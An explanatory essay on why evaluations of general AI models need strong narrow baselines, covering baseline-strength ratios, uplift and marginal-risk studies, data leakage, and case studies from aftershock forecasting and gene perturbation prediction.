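# Why AI capability and risk assessments need strong narrow baselines, not just chance baselines

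## What a baseline is and what it changes

A baseline is the alternative that researchers compare a system's result with. A program that answers 80 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly may be excellent or pointless, depending on what a coin toss or a thirty-year-old formula would score on the same questions. Any claim about what artificial intelligence can do therefore depends partly on the choice of baseline.

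Choosing a baseline is harder for general models, such as the large language models behind chatbots like ChatGPT, which learn from broad data and serve many tasks. Many of the tasks people now test them on already had a narrow tool, meaning a model, program or formula for one job, such as predicting electricity demand or searching software for flaws. Companies and governments use test scores to judge how capable a model is and how dangerous it might be, and comparing the model with the narrow tool can change either judgment.

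### Chance, other models, people and narrow tools

The weakest baseline is a chance baseline, also called a trivial predictor. It is the score of random guessing, or of a fixed rule that learns nothing, such as always giving the most common answer. Guessing evenly among *m* possible answers is right 1/*m* of the time on average, so a model that does better has probably learned something relevant to the task. Beating chance doesn't establish how much the model has learned or whether it matters.

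Even a chance baseline is easy to set too low. Users of language models often try many prompts and report the best one, but the best of many random guessers also beats 50 percent. On 100 yes-or-no questions, the luckiest of ten guessers scores 57.5 percent on average. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) tested six small language models on 16 tasks with up to 200 prompts each. The best prompt beat the ordinary chance baseline in 255 experiments. In 56 of those, it did no better than the expected top score among as many random guessers as there were prompts.

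Fixed rules can also be hard to beat. *Stronger Baseline Models* (Wolfrath et al., 2024) reexamined several published medical prediction models, including one that predicted deaths among roughly 29,000 people with COVID-19 with just over 90 percent accuracy. Only 1.83 percent of the patients died, so a rule that predicts survival for everybody would be correct about 98 percent of the time. That rule is useless because it never predicts a death. The model may still have some value, but its 90 percent accuracy is not evidence of it.

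Peer comparison means judging a general model against other general models, usually on a leaderboard. It suits a buyer who has already decided to use one of them. According to *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the evaluation methods that AI regulation relies on are largely of this type. Some leaderboards do not measure task performance. The French government's *compar:IA* (2026), for example, ranks models by which answers its users prefer, and its designers describe the ranking as indicative only. Where leaderboards do measure performance, the order near the top is often noise. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimated the uncertainty in the rankings of 14 benchmarks (standard test sets) and found more than one model in the leading group on 12 of them. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) came to a similar view of close ranks among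 agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. Arguably the larger problem is that even a perfectly measured ranking would not show whether the top model is any good, because a tool that was not included might outperform every model on the leaderboard.

Comparing a model with people helps assess whether it could do a person's work, but reports often omit details about the human baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) reviewed 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle both images and text. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for its participants. A rushed volunteer and a specialist with plenty of time are very different baselines. Giving the specialist the usual software instead of pencil and paper also changes the baseline greatly.

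A narrow baseline is the specialized software people could already use for a task. Comparing a general model with it shows whether the model adds anything to what was already available. A general model that performs worse may still be useful. One system that comes close to fifty specialized programs may be worth more than any one of them, and a beginner may be able to use a chatbot but not the specialist's program. But these are claims about convenience and access, and they need separate evidence.

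### Simple baseline strength

A single number can express how much of a complex model's advantage a simpler one already provides. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, an audit of 36 published studies, call it simple baseline strength:

simple baseline strength = (simple model − trivial predictor) ÷ (complex model − trivial predictor)

Each term is a score on the same test. A ratio of 0 means the simple model only matches the trivial predictor, and a negative ratio means it does worse. A ratio of 1 means the simple model matches the complex model, and a ratio above 1 means it does better. The formula also works for measures where lower is better, such as error rates, because the numerator and denominator both change sign. The ratio is meaningful only if the complex model beats the trivial predictor.

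On a hypothetical test, random guessing scores 50 and a narrow tool, used as the simple model, scores 78. Two general models, A and B, score 80 and 75.

| System | Score | Points above chance | Strength of the narrow tool against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model A | 80 | 30 | 28/30 = 0.93 |
| Narrow tool | 78 | 28 | |
| General model B | 75 | 25 | 28/25 = 1.12 |
| Chance | 50 | 0 | |

A's developer could truthfully report a 30-point lead over chance, but A leads the tool by only 2 points, so the tool alone achieves 93 percent of A's gain over chance. B looks respectable on a leaderboard because it is five points behind A and far above chance, yet anyone who switched from the tool to B would get worse results.

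Now suppose that 70 percent of the correct answers on this test are "yes". A rule that always answers "yes" scores 70, and it is as reasonable a choice of trivial predictor as the coin toss. With this rule, the tool's strength falls to 8/10, or 0.80, against A and rises to 8/5, or 1.60, against B, even though none of the systems has changed. The formula can be rewritten as 1 − (complex − simple) ÷ (complex − trivial), which shows that changing the trivial predictor leaves the gap between the two models the same but changes the scale on which it is measured. As long as the complex model still beats the trivial predictor, this change cannot turn a losing tool into a winning one. It can make a clear gap look like a near tie, so a reported strength means little unless the trivial predictor is reported too.

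The idea is older than its name. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, computed the same ratio for linear discriminant analysis, perhaps the earliest formal classification method. On one of his data sets, always picking the most common class had an error rate of 76 percent, compared with 8.3 percent for linear discriminant analysis and 1.4 percent for the best method in the literature. Linear discriminant analysis therefore achieved 0.907 of the best method's improvement over always picking the most common class, but it made nearly six times as many errors as the best method.

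Hand and one of his critics, the statistician Friedman, disagreed about whether the ratio of errors or the difference in error rates matters more, and Hand's *Rejoinder* (2006) grants that both were right. The ratio may be the better guide for a task like reading zip codes, where conditions hardly change. In credit scoring, the population of applicants drifts, and a small difference in error rates can disappear before anybody benefits from it. The choice matters little in the invented example, because the tool's 22 errors per hundred and A's 20 are close by either measure. Where mistakes are rare and serious, a strength of 0.9 is a weak reason to do without the complex model.

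### Uplift and marginal risk

Studies of misuse often test people using a model, because the concern is what a person could do with its help. These studies measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. Researchers usually assign participants at random to either a group that gets the system or a control group that doesn't.

Suppose that 30 of every 100 people with the system succeed, compared with 20 of every 100 in the control group. The uplift is 10 percentage points as a difference and 1.5 as a ratio. The difference gives the extra successes to expect from a given number of attempts, and the ratio gives the factor by which existing successes would multiply. The two measures can rank results differently. Going from 1 success in 100 to 3 triples the rate but adds only 2 percentage points, whereas going from 60 to 80 adds 20 points but raises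 the rate by only a third. A reader who knows only one of the figures needs the control group's success rate to work out the other.

Both figures depend on what the control group has. Suppose its 20 percent success rate came from people with an internet connection. If the researchers had allowed only a textbook and 5 percent had succeeded, the same AI system would show an uplift of 25 points, or a ratio of 6. If they had provided specialized software and 28 percent had succeeded, the uplift would be only 2 points. Saying only that the control group worked without the AI system is therefore incomplete. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift relative to other publicly available research and tools. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The researchers gave participants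 without the model a traditional search engine. Some of those participants later revised their work with the model's help, so the researchers could estimate separately how much the model helped people start from nothing and how much it improved what they already had.

Control groups in uplift studies vary widely. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers with experience of such studies and heard of control groups with basic internet search, with other software, and with access to human experts. One interviewee pointed out that programmers already had autocomplete before Copilot, an AI coding assistant. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, notes that search engines increasingly include AI, so a control group using internet search may get some of the treatment by accident. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found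 that leading AI organizations do not agree on what uplift means, and proposed a template that requires researchers to state what each claimed effect is "compared with".

Marginal risk is a wider notion. It is the risk that a model adds to what existing technology already makes possible. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out six steps for assessing it: (1) describe who might cause the harm, by what broad steps and with what resources; (2) assess the risk that exists without the model; (3) assess the defenses already in place; (4) gather evidence that the model adds risk; (5) assess how easily society could defend against the added risk; and (6) state the assumptions behind the analysis. An uplift study provides evidence about the risk with and without the model, but little about the defenses. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven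 earlier studies of misuse against the six steps, and they judged the analysis incomplete in six of them.

The framework can raise an estimate as well as lower it. A model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia duplicates an existing risk. But Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of openly released models considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, even though photo-editing software had long made such images possible. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers center their reasoning on marginal risk, and gives search engines as an example of an older technology to compare against.

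If evaluators compare each new model only with what is already available that year, including the previous year's models, each increase can look small while the total grows large. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem. Evaluators can address this by also comparing each model with a fixed reference point, such as the tools available in a particular year.

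### What makes a narrow baseline strong

A narrow baseline also misleads if nobody has tried to make it good. A strong baseline is one that researchers have tuned properly and given the same data and test as the system they compare it with. Wolfrath and colleagues add that a doctor should be able to follow its reasoning directly, which makes sense in a hospital but isn't needed in general, since a narrow baseline can be an opaque neural network.

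Tuning means adjusting a model to the task, and the COVID-19 study shows why it can matter for baselines. The original researchers had compared their neural network with simpler models but had not adjusted those models for how rare deaths were. Wolfrath and colleagues refitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula for yes-or-no outcomes, with extra weight on the rare deaths. They measured how often a model ranks a patient who died above one who survived, a test on which guessing scores 0.5. The network had scored about 0.7. The reweighted regression scored about 0.83, on a slightly different split of the data.

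Researchers can't easily give a baseline and a language model equal data, because the language model's training text covers much of the internet. They can at least give both systems the same examples and inputs for the task. The test should also be large and varied enough for a difference in scores to be meaningful. In a study of heart disease, Wolfrath and colleagues rebuilt a transformer (the type of neural network that underlies language models) and found it 90 percent accurate on patients from Cleveland, against 87 percent for logistic regression. The Cleveland data set has 303 patients, and the original study kept a tenth of them for testing. In a test of that size, the gap is about one patient. On patients from other hospitals, logistic regression did better, with 74 percent accuracy against the transformer's 70.

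Both systems need to be scored on the same metric, preferably one that reflects how they will be used. In a 2019 competition to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the winning team had a ranking score of 0.868 on the training data. The organizers also measured clinical usefulness, penalizing missed cases. On that measure, the top five teams all scored below zero at a hospital whose data no team had seen.

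Claims about speed also need a comparison at equal accuracy. Most numerical methods, such as those that simulate the flow of air or water, run faster if the user accepts a rougher answer. A neural network that gives a rough answer quickly should therefore be compared with the standard method at a similarly rough setting, not at its slowest and most exact. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed work on such fluid problems and found that most claims of beating a standard method relied on weak baselines.

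Finally, the test has to be free of data leakage, in which information from the test reaches a model during training and inflates its score. Preparing the training and test data together can be enough to cause it. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) collected 20 papers that document errors in machine-learning research across 17 fields. Leakage occurred in all 17, and the errors affected 329 papers.

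Test questions can also leak into a language model's training in other ways. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that the test files themselves can end up in the training text, blog posts and teaching materials can discuss the questions, or a developer can include them on purpose to raise the score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found models that could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for the leaked items lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking. When a general model is compared with a narrow tool, leakage is probably a bigger problem for the general model. An outsider can check a tool's few thousand training examples against the test one by one, but hardly anyone outside the developer can do that for a large language model.

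## Aftershock locations: a deep network and a two-parameter model

A large earthquake, or mainshock, sets off smaller ones around it, called aftershocks. Seismologists have good empirical rules for how large aftershocks become and how quickly they die down, but forecasting where they will strike is harder. In August 2018, *Nature* published a paper by a team from Harvard and Google that used a neural network for this task. The journal's news service reported that artificial intelligence "nails" the prediction of aftershocks. The Zurich researchers Mignan and Broccardo then matched the network's score using a formula with two adjustable numbers, in a 2019 comment in *Nature* titled *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*.

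### The network and its score

DeVries, Viégas and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, divided the rock around 118 mainshocks into cubes 5 kilometers on a side. For each cube, they calculated how the mainshock had changed the stress in the rock. Fully describing this change takes six numbers because stress acts in different directions. The network's 12 inputs were the absolute values of these six numbers and their negatives. It had six layers of 50 units, with 13,451 adjustable parameters, and its output was the probability that the cube had at least one aftershock, in most cases within a year. The team trained it on about three quarters of the mainshocks, with more than 131,000 aftershocks, and tested it on the rest, with more than 30,000.

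They compared the network with the Coulomb failure stress change, perhaps the most widely used criterion for explaining where aftershocks occur. It estimates whether the mainshock pushed nearby faults closer to slipping, and seismologists have to assume which way those faults run to calculate it. Other researchers had already disputed how well the criterion works.

The score was the AUC, or area under the curve. A forecast gives each cube a number, and the user picks a cutoff above which to expect aftershocks. Lowering the cutoff catches more of the cubes that had aftershocks but also flags more of the quiet ones. The curve plots the share of aftershock cubes caught against the share of quiet cubes flagged at every cutoff. This is the same ranking score as in the COVID-19 study, and here it is the probability that a random cube with aftershocks gets a higher number than a random cube without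 any. Chance is 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

The network had an AUC of 0.849, while the Coulomb criterion had an AUC of 0.583, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. Both gave mostly false alarms. Only about 1.8 percent of the cubes in the training data had aftershocks, and when the network predicted aftershocks in a test cube, it was right 6 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for the Coulomb criterion.

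### One neuron

Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, the preprint of their comment, first rebuilt the network and got the same AUC. They then replaced it with logistic regression, which amounts to a neural network with a single unit. Its one input, *x*, was a summary of the stress change, such as the sum of the six absolute values:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁ log₁₀ *x*))

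This model, with only β₀ and β₁ to fit, also reached an AUC of about 0.85. The AUC depends only on how a forecast ranks the cubes, and the formula ranks them in the order of *x*, the stress measure. Sorting the cubes by *x*, without fitting either parameter, would therefore give the same AUC.

Mignan and Broccardo then did without stress altogether. Nobody measures the stress change around a rupture directly. Seismologists calculate it from assumptions about the rock and estimates of how far the fault moved. A second regression used the distance *r* from the cube to the rupture and the average slip *d*, which is how far the two sides of the fault moved past each other, both in meters:

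probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ *r* + 1.16 log₁₀ *d*))

For a mainshock with one meter of slip, the two-parameter model gives 0.71 at 10 kilometers and 0.19 at 100 kilometers. The slip coefficient is half the size of the distance coefficient, so an earthquake with four times the slip produces the same value twice as far away. The values are useful for ranking cubes but are much too high as probabilities, because the training data was balanced between cubes with and without aftershocks. The model's AUC was 0.86.

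The last column below gives the simple baseline strength of each model against the network, with an AUC of 0.5 as the trivial predictor.

| Forecast | Fitted parameters | AUC | Strength against the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coulomb criterion | none | 0.583 | 0.24 |
| Regression on one stress measure | 2 | 0.85 | about 1.00 |
| Regression on distance and slip | 3 | 0.86 | about 1.03 |
| Deep network | 13,451 | 0.849 | |

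### Why so small a model was enough

The absolute values explain much of it. A mainshock raises the stress in some directions and lowers it in others, which gives a Coulomb map its distinctive lobes. Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)*, point out that this pattern disappears without the signs. The remaining values mostly reflect the distance from the rupture, scaled by the size of the slip. DeVries and colleagues saw the same thing when their network, run on an idealized fault, predicted a raised risk within about 10 kilometers in every direction. Seismologists already knew that aftershocks thin out with distance, roughly as a power law, and the distance-and-slip formula is essentially that law.

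The layout of the data also left little structure for a deep network to learn. Each cube was a separate example with 12 numbers, so the network could not detect shapes across neighboring cubes, as an image model would across pixels. Mignan (2019), in *Forecasting aftershocks*, compares this with reading handwritten digits, where a network takes in 784 pixels at once and two hidden layers are enough. Much smaller networks did equally well on the aftershock data, including one with a single hidden layer of 30 units.

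The reason the Coulomb criterion did so badly is less clear. Mignan suspects that the 2018 team calculated it as if the mainshock had relieved only part of the stress in the region. If the calculation assumed that all the stress was relieved, the Coulomb criterion might also score about 0.85. Mignan calls this speculation, but if it is right, the baseline was weak partly because of how the team set it up.

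### The reply

Nature also published a *Reply* (2019) by Meade, the network study's senior author. According to Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019), Meade wrote that the close match between the network and a simpler model was "a core result of our paper".

In the 2018 paper, DeVries and colleagues reported that two existing stress measures each had an AUC of about 0.847 on the same test: the maximum change in shear stress and the von Mises yield criterion, which engineers use to judge when a material will give way. When they left out the deepest cubes, the network scored 0.833 and the two measures 0.838. They presented the network as a way to find which physical quantities matter without assuming anything about fault direction. With it, they identified those two measures and a third, the sum of the absolute values, which they believed nobody had proposed before.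 Each of the three accounted for more than 98 percent of the variation in the network's forecast for idealized faults. In a conference abstract from the same month, *Deep learning for aftershock location patterns and the earthquake cycle*, DeVries, Thompson and colleagues (2018) also argued that trained networks can offer physical insight and need not be black boxes.

DeVries and Meade had given a similar answer to an earlier critic, the data scientist Rajiv Shah. Shah suspected data leakage because the network had scored higher on the test data than on the training data. DeVries and Meade replied that they had set out to gain insight into aftershock patterns and had done so. Nature declined to issue a correction.

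Meade's description of the paper is accurate, but it doesn't justify the network as a forecasting tool. If a single stress measure does as well, the improvement over the Coulomb criterion comes from the measure, not from deep learning. The 2018 paper's abstract compared the network's 0.849 with the Coulomb criterion's 0.583 but omitted the stress measure's 0.847, so someone who read only the abstract would have missed this.

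The claim of physical insight is harder to judge. Mignan and Broccardo say that Meade, DeVries and others had already obtained AUCs of about 0.85 with such stress measures in a 2017 paper. If so, the network mostly confirmed an earlier finding. Distance and slip also predict aftershocks as well as the stress measures do, so the AUC doesn't show whether aftershocks respond to shear stress or simply happen close to the fault.

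### ETAS and the newer networks

Weak comparisons were common in this field. Mignan and Broccardo reviewed 77 studies that used neural networks to predict earthquakes and found that only 47 percent compared the network with any baseline. About a fifth of those used shuffled data or a Poisson process, in which earthquakes occur independently of one another at a constant average rate. Earthquakes come in clusters, so a model can beat a Poisson process just by learning that one earthquake tends to follow another.

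The standard statistical model of this clustering is the epidemic-type aftershock sequence model, or ETAS, which dates from 1988. It treats earthquakes a little like infections, in that each one can trigger others, which can trigger more:

expected rate = background rate + the sum of the boosts from all past earthquakes

In ETAS, each earthquake raises the rate of later ones by an amount that grows exponentially with its magnitude and fades with time and distance. A typical version has nine fitted parameters. Government agencies in California, New Zealand, Italy, Japan and Switzerland have adopted ETAS for forecasting, even though it has known flaws. The model doesn't allow an earthquake to lower the later rate, and it usually spreads aftershocks evenly in all directions, although real ones tend to line up along faults.

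Stockman, Lawson and Werner (2024), in *EarthquakeNPP*, compared ETAS with five neural point processes, which are networks that use past events to learn when and where the next ones are likely, without a fixed formula for the boosts. Published papers had claimed success with earthquakes for all five, but none of the models had been compared with ETAS. The usual test for such models covered Japan from 1990 to 2020 but left out the 14 months around the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake of 2011, the largest ever recorded there. It also alternated training and test periods, so a model could learn from aftershocks of the earthquakes it was supposed to forecast.

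Stockman and colleagues used Californian data from 1971 to 2021 and always tested on later years than they trained on. None of the five networks outperformed ETAS. For three of them, the team could calculate the probability the model had assigned to the earthquakes that happened. These networks came close to ETAS on timing and occasionally beat it, but ETAS was consistently better on location. The other two networks work by simulation, so the team ran 10,000 simulations for every day of the test period and checked whether the real day fell within the expected range. On the statewide catalog, the number of earthquakes fell within that range on 95.8 percent of days for ETAS and on 86.2 and 86.7 percent for the two networks. On a southern California catalog, one network passed the location test on only 6.1 percent of days, compared with 88.3 percent for ETAS.

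However, ETAS uses the magnitude of every past earthquake, whereas the networks could not use magnitude, and some used only the previous 20 events. The networks did worst after large earthquakes, where magnitude matters most, and best in quiet periods. The result is therefore stronger evidence against these five designs than against neural networks in general. Two earlier networks that used magnitude but not location had moderately outperformed a version of ETAS that forecasts only timing.

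A small fix to the baseline can still erase a network's lead. Alim (2026), in *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts*, rechecked a network from an earlier version of the same paper, which forecasts the weekly number of earthquakes in each cell of a map of Central Asia. The network had a separate adjustment for each cell, which the linear model it had beaten lacked. Once Alim gave the linear model a constant for each cell, the network's error was 3.4 percent lower, a difference well within the range of chance. That difference came from one week in one cell, out of 4,420 observations. Without that observation, the network was 0.7 percent worse.

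Alim also found a weakness in ETAS. A version that forecasts only timing predicted fewer than one case of a cell having three or more earthquakes in a week, but six occurred. Adding one parameter for extra variability raised the predicted number to 4.45, which is statistically compatible with six.

One recent neural model does beat ETAS, at least on timing. In *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built Fusion, which combines an ETAS forecast with the output of a neural network that takes the last 20 earthquakes as input. Fusion also uses the Gutenberg–Richter law, which describes how much rarer large earthquakes are than small ones. The team tested it on three periods of the 2016–2017 earthquakes in central Italy, with only earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more as targets. Fusion's timing forecast was better than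 that of ETAS for 54.9, 58.4 and 57.3 percent of the targets, compared with about 50 percent if the two models were equally good. The last figure is based on just 150 earthquakes. Fusion also had the best average timing score on all five Californian catalogs from EarthquakeNPP.

In these comparisons, Fusion used earthquakes as small as magnitude 0.6 in one catalog, while ETAS used only those of magnitude 3 and above. Xiong and colleagues argue that this cutoff is the strongest reliable setting for ETAS, because catalogs miss many small earthquakes and the gaps distort its estimates. For Italy, they also ran ETAS with the smaller earthquakes included, and Fusion still generally did better. Fusion's lead shrank as they removed small earthquakes from the input, and ETAS matched or beat it in several settings once everything below about magnitude 2.3 was gone. Much of Fusion's advantage therefore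 seems to come from small earthquakes that ETAS can't use well.

Fusion did not forecast the sizes of the next earthquakes better than ETAS, except on one of the five Californian catalogs. It also does not forecast where they will be, which is what the 2018 network was built to do. In *Can Domain-Informed Design Improve Neural Spatio-Temporal Point Processes for Earthquake Forecasting?*, Tian, Stockman and colleagues (2026) are studying whether inputs and training methods from seismology help networks that forecast both time and place.

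## Gene perturbation: foundation models and linear models

A formula with two adjustable parameters matched the small aftershock network. Biologists have had much the same argument about far larger models, which predict what happens inside a cell when someone turns one of its genes up or down.

A human cell has roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes. A gene's activity, or expression, is the amount of RNA the cell copies from it. Biologists can perturb a chosen gene, meaning raise or lower its activity, with CRISPR tools, which are better known for editing DNA. Because genes regulate one another, perturbing one can change the expression of many others. The Perturb-seq method records these changes in large numbers of single cells. But 20,000 genes form about 200 million pairs, and responses can differ between cell types, so no laboratory could test every combination. A model that predicted the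 effects of untested perturbations well could help researchers decide which experiments to run.

Two of the best-known candidates, scGPT and scFoundation, are foundation models. Their developers pretrained them on expression data from millions of cells, then fine-tuned them on perturbation data. A third model, GEARS, has no such pretraining and instead uses a public catalog of gene functions to treat an untested gene like tested genes with similar roles. The papers introducing the three models, all published in 2024, reported success at predicting the effects of perturbations.

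### Pairs of genes and the additive baseline

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested these three models and four others. One of the four, CPA, is an earlier deep learning model for perturbations. The other three, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE, are foundation models that weren't designed for this task, so the team added a linear step to turn their output into gene expression predictions.

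The first test used data from an experiment in which biologists raised the activity of 100 individual genes and 124 pairs of genes in K562 cells, a leukemia cell line. The data covered the expression of 19,264 genes. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues fine-tuned the models on all 100 single perturbations and 62 of the pairs, then tested them on the other 62 pairs. They did this five times with different random splits.

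They compared the models with two baselines. The "no change" baseline predicts that the perturbed cells will look like the unperturbed control cells. The additive baseline assumes that the effects of the two genes simply add up:

predicted expression after A and B = expression after A + expression after B − expression in control cells

If a gene's expression is 3.0 in control cells, 4.0 after perturbing A and 3.5 after perturbing B, the additive baseline predicts 4.5 after perturbing both. These values are logarithms, so adding the changes is the same as multiplying the fold changes on the original scale. If A doubles a gene's RNA and B triples it, the baseline predicts a sixfold increase. The baseline has no parameters to fit and, unlike the deep models, doesn't use the 62 training pairs.

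The team measured error as the Euclidean distance between the predicted and observed expression of the 1,000 most highly expressed genes. All seven deep models had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline. The overall result was the same when the team selected other genes or instead measured the correlation between predicted and observed changes.

Biologists test pairs of genes largely to find interactions, where the joint effect differs from the sum of the single effects. The additive baseline never predicts an interaction. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a perturbed pair and a measured gene, or about 4 percent. They checked whether the deep models could find them, counting a model as predicting an interaction wherever its prediction was far enough from the additive one. None of the models did better than the no-change baseline,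 which by this rule predicts an interaction wherever the sum of the two single effects is large.

The models mostly predicted buffering interactions, in which the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the individual effects. They rarely predicted synergistic interactions, in which the joint effect is larger than that sum, and those predictions were seldom right. For most genes, scGPT, UCE and scBERT gave the same prediction regardless of which genes were perturbed. Predictions from GEARS and scFoundation varied, but considerably less than the real data.

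### Genes that nobody has perturbed yet

The harder task is to predict the effect of perturbing a gene that was not perturbed in the training data. The additive baseline cannot be used here because there are no single effects to add. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used three data sets in which biologists had lowered the activity of individual genes, two from the K562 cell line and one from RPE1.

The simplest baseline for this task is the mean baseline, a trivial predictor in the sense used earlier. It averages the expression profiles of all the training perturbations and predicts that average no matter which gene was perturbed.

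The team's other baseline was a linear model:

**Y** ≈ **G W P**ᵀ + **b**

**Y** is a table of expression values with one row per measured gene and one column per perturbation. **b** is the mean baseline, one number per measured gene. **G** describes each measured gene with ten numbers, **P** describes each perturbation with ten numbers, and **W** is a 10 × 10 table of weights that links the two. For a single gene *i* and perturbation *j*, the prediction is the gene's average plus a weighted sum of products:

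*Y*ᵢⱼ ≈ *b*ᵢ + Σₖ Σₗ *G*ᵢₖ *W*ₖₗ *P*ⱼₗ

The team obtained **G** by running a principal component analysis on the training data. This standard method condenses a large table into a few numbers per row while keeping as much of the variation as possible. The team reused these numbers for **P**, so the ten numbers that describe how gene X responds when other genes are perturbed also describe the perturbation of X. The model can therefore make a prediction for a gene that nobody has perturbed, as long as its expression was measured. The team then had to fit only **W**, by minimizing the squared error on the training data with a small penalty that keeps the weights stable.

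None of the deep models consistently beat either the mean baseline or the linear model. The comparison excluded two of the seven models, CPA because it isn't designed for unseen perturbations, and scFoundation because it needs data on a fixed list of genes, most of which were missing from these data sets.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues then tested whether the deep models had learned anything useful. They extracted the numerical descriptions of genes from scGPT and scFoundation and used them as **G** in the linear model, and used GEARS's descriptions of perturbations as **P**. With these, the linear model matched or outperformed scGPT and GEARS themselves. With the descriptions from scGPT and scFoundation, it also outperformed the mean baseline, so pretraining had taught those models something. But those descriptions gave no consistent advantage over descriptions taken from the training data.

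The linear model consistently outperformed all the other approaches when **P** came from perturbation experiments in a different cell line. The team used data from K562 cells to predict perturbations in RPE1 cells, and vice versa. The predictions were best for genes that behaved similarly in the two lines. Knowing the effects of the same perturbation in another cell line helped more than having millions of profiles of unperturbed cells.

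The team tried not to handicap the deep models and asked the models' original developers to check its code. CPA's developers submitted a correction, but it made CPA's results worse, so the team reported the original ones. However, the team limited fine-tuning to three days, which for scFoundation meant five passes through the data. All the cells came from cancer cell lines, which Geneformer's developers had deliberately excluded from its training. The team also used only four data sets, but chose them because the papers on GEARS, scGPT and scFoundation had used them.

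Those papers reached the opposite conclusion on the same data. They did include baselines, but Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues think some were easy to beat. One was CPA, which cannot really handle unseen perturbations and was particularly weak on pairs. Another was a linear model in the scGPT paper, which appears to have been set up so that it predicted no change for any perturbation it had not seen. The scGPT paper therefore showed only that scGPT beats that particular linear model.

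### Whether the tests rewarded the average

Several other groups found that deep models struggled to beat simple baselines. The most serious reply, *Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025), accepts these results but argues that common metrics reward a model for predicting the average, which makes the mean baseline look much better than it should.

One cause is that perturbed cells tend to differ from control cells in the same way whichever gene was perturbed. In an invented data set with six genes, every perturbation stresses the cell and shifts genes 1 to 4 by +2, −2, +2 and −2. One perturbation that is missing from the training data also raises gene 5 by 1, its only specific effect. The mean baseline correctly predicts the shared shift but misses the rise in gene 5. A better model also predicts half of that rise.

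A popular metric is the correlation between the predicted and observed changes, both measured from control cells. Mejia and colleagues propose measuring changes from the average perturbed cell instead, which removes the shared shift, and scoring predictions with a version of *R*²:

*R*² = 1 − Σ *w*ᵢ(Δᵢ − Δ̂ᵢ)² ÷ Σ *w*ᵢ(Δᵢ − Δ̄)²

Here Δᵢ is the observed change in gene *i*, Δ̂ᵢ is the predicted change, Δ̄ is the weighted average of the observed changes, and the weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1. With equal weights, the two metrics give very different pictures of the example:

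| Prediction | Correlation of changes from control cells | *R*² of changes from the average perturbed cell |
|---|---|---|
| Mean baseline | 0.97 | −0.2 |
| Shared shift plus half the specific effect | 0.99 | 0.7 |

On the first metric, the mean baseline is nearly perfect, so the better model has almost no room to improve on it. On the second, the mean baseline predicts zero change for every gene, so it can never score above zero. Mejia and colleagues tested this explanation on two real data sets by exaggerating or removing the difference between control cells and perturbed cells. The mean baseline scored better when that difference was larger.

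The other cause is dilution. Most perturbations noticeably change only a small share of genes, so an error averaged over thousands of genes consists mostly of noise in the rest. Predicting the average keeps that noise low. On one data set, Mejia and colleagues used half of the cells with a given perturbation to "predict" the other half. This is about as good as a prediction can get, since both halves come from the same experiment. Yet it scored worse than the mean baseline on ordinary squared error, because it was based on only 32 cells per perturbation and was therefore noisier. When they gave more weight to the genes that each perturbation changes most, the split-half prediction scored best.

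They also retrained GEARS to minimize the weighted error. On pairs of genes, its median *R*² rose from −0.068 to 0.555, not far below the split-half prediction. An unweighted correlation over the most affected genes also rose, which suggests that GEARS did not improve only because it was trained on the same weights that the metric uses. The improvement was smaller on unseen genes, where the retrained GEARS beat the mean baseline when they counted only the 5 percent of perturbations that changed the most genes.

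Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, extended the argument to 14 data sets and 13 metrics. They call a metric well calibrated if it reliably separates uninformative predictions from predictions known to be good. They found that on such metrics deep models beat the control, mean and linear baselines, and in some cases the additive baseline on pairs of perturbations.

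I think this reply succeeds against part of the original result.

The mean baseline's good scores on unseen genes now look like weak evidence that deep models learn nothing. The result for pairs is harder to dismiss, because the additive baseline makes a different prediction for every pair and so gains nothing from a metric that rewards ignoring the perturbation. Miller and colleagues report that deep models beat this baseline only in some cases. On unseen genes, the linear model with data from another cell line consistently beat the mean under the original metric, so that metric did not make the mean unbeatable.

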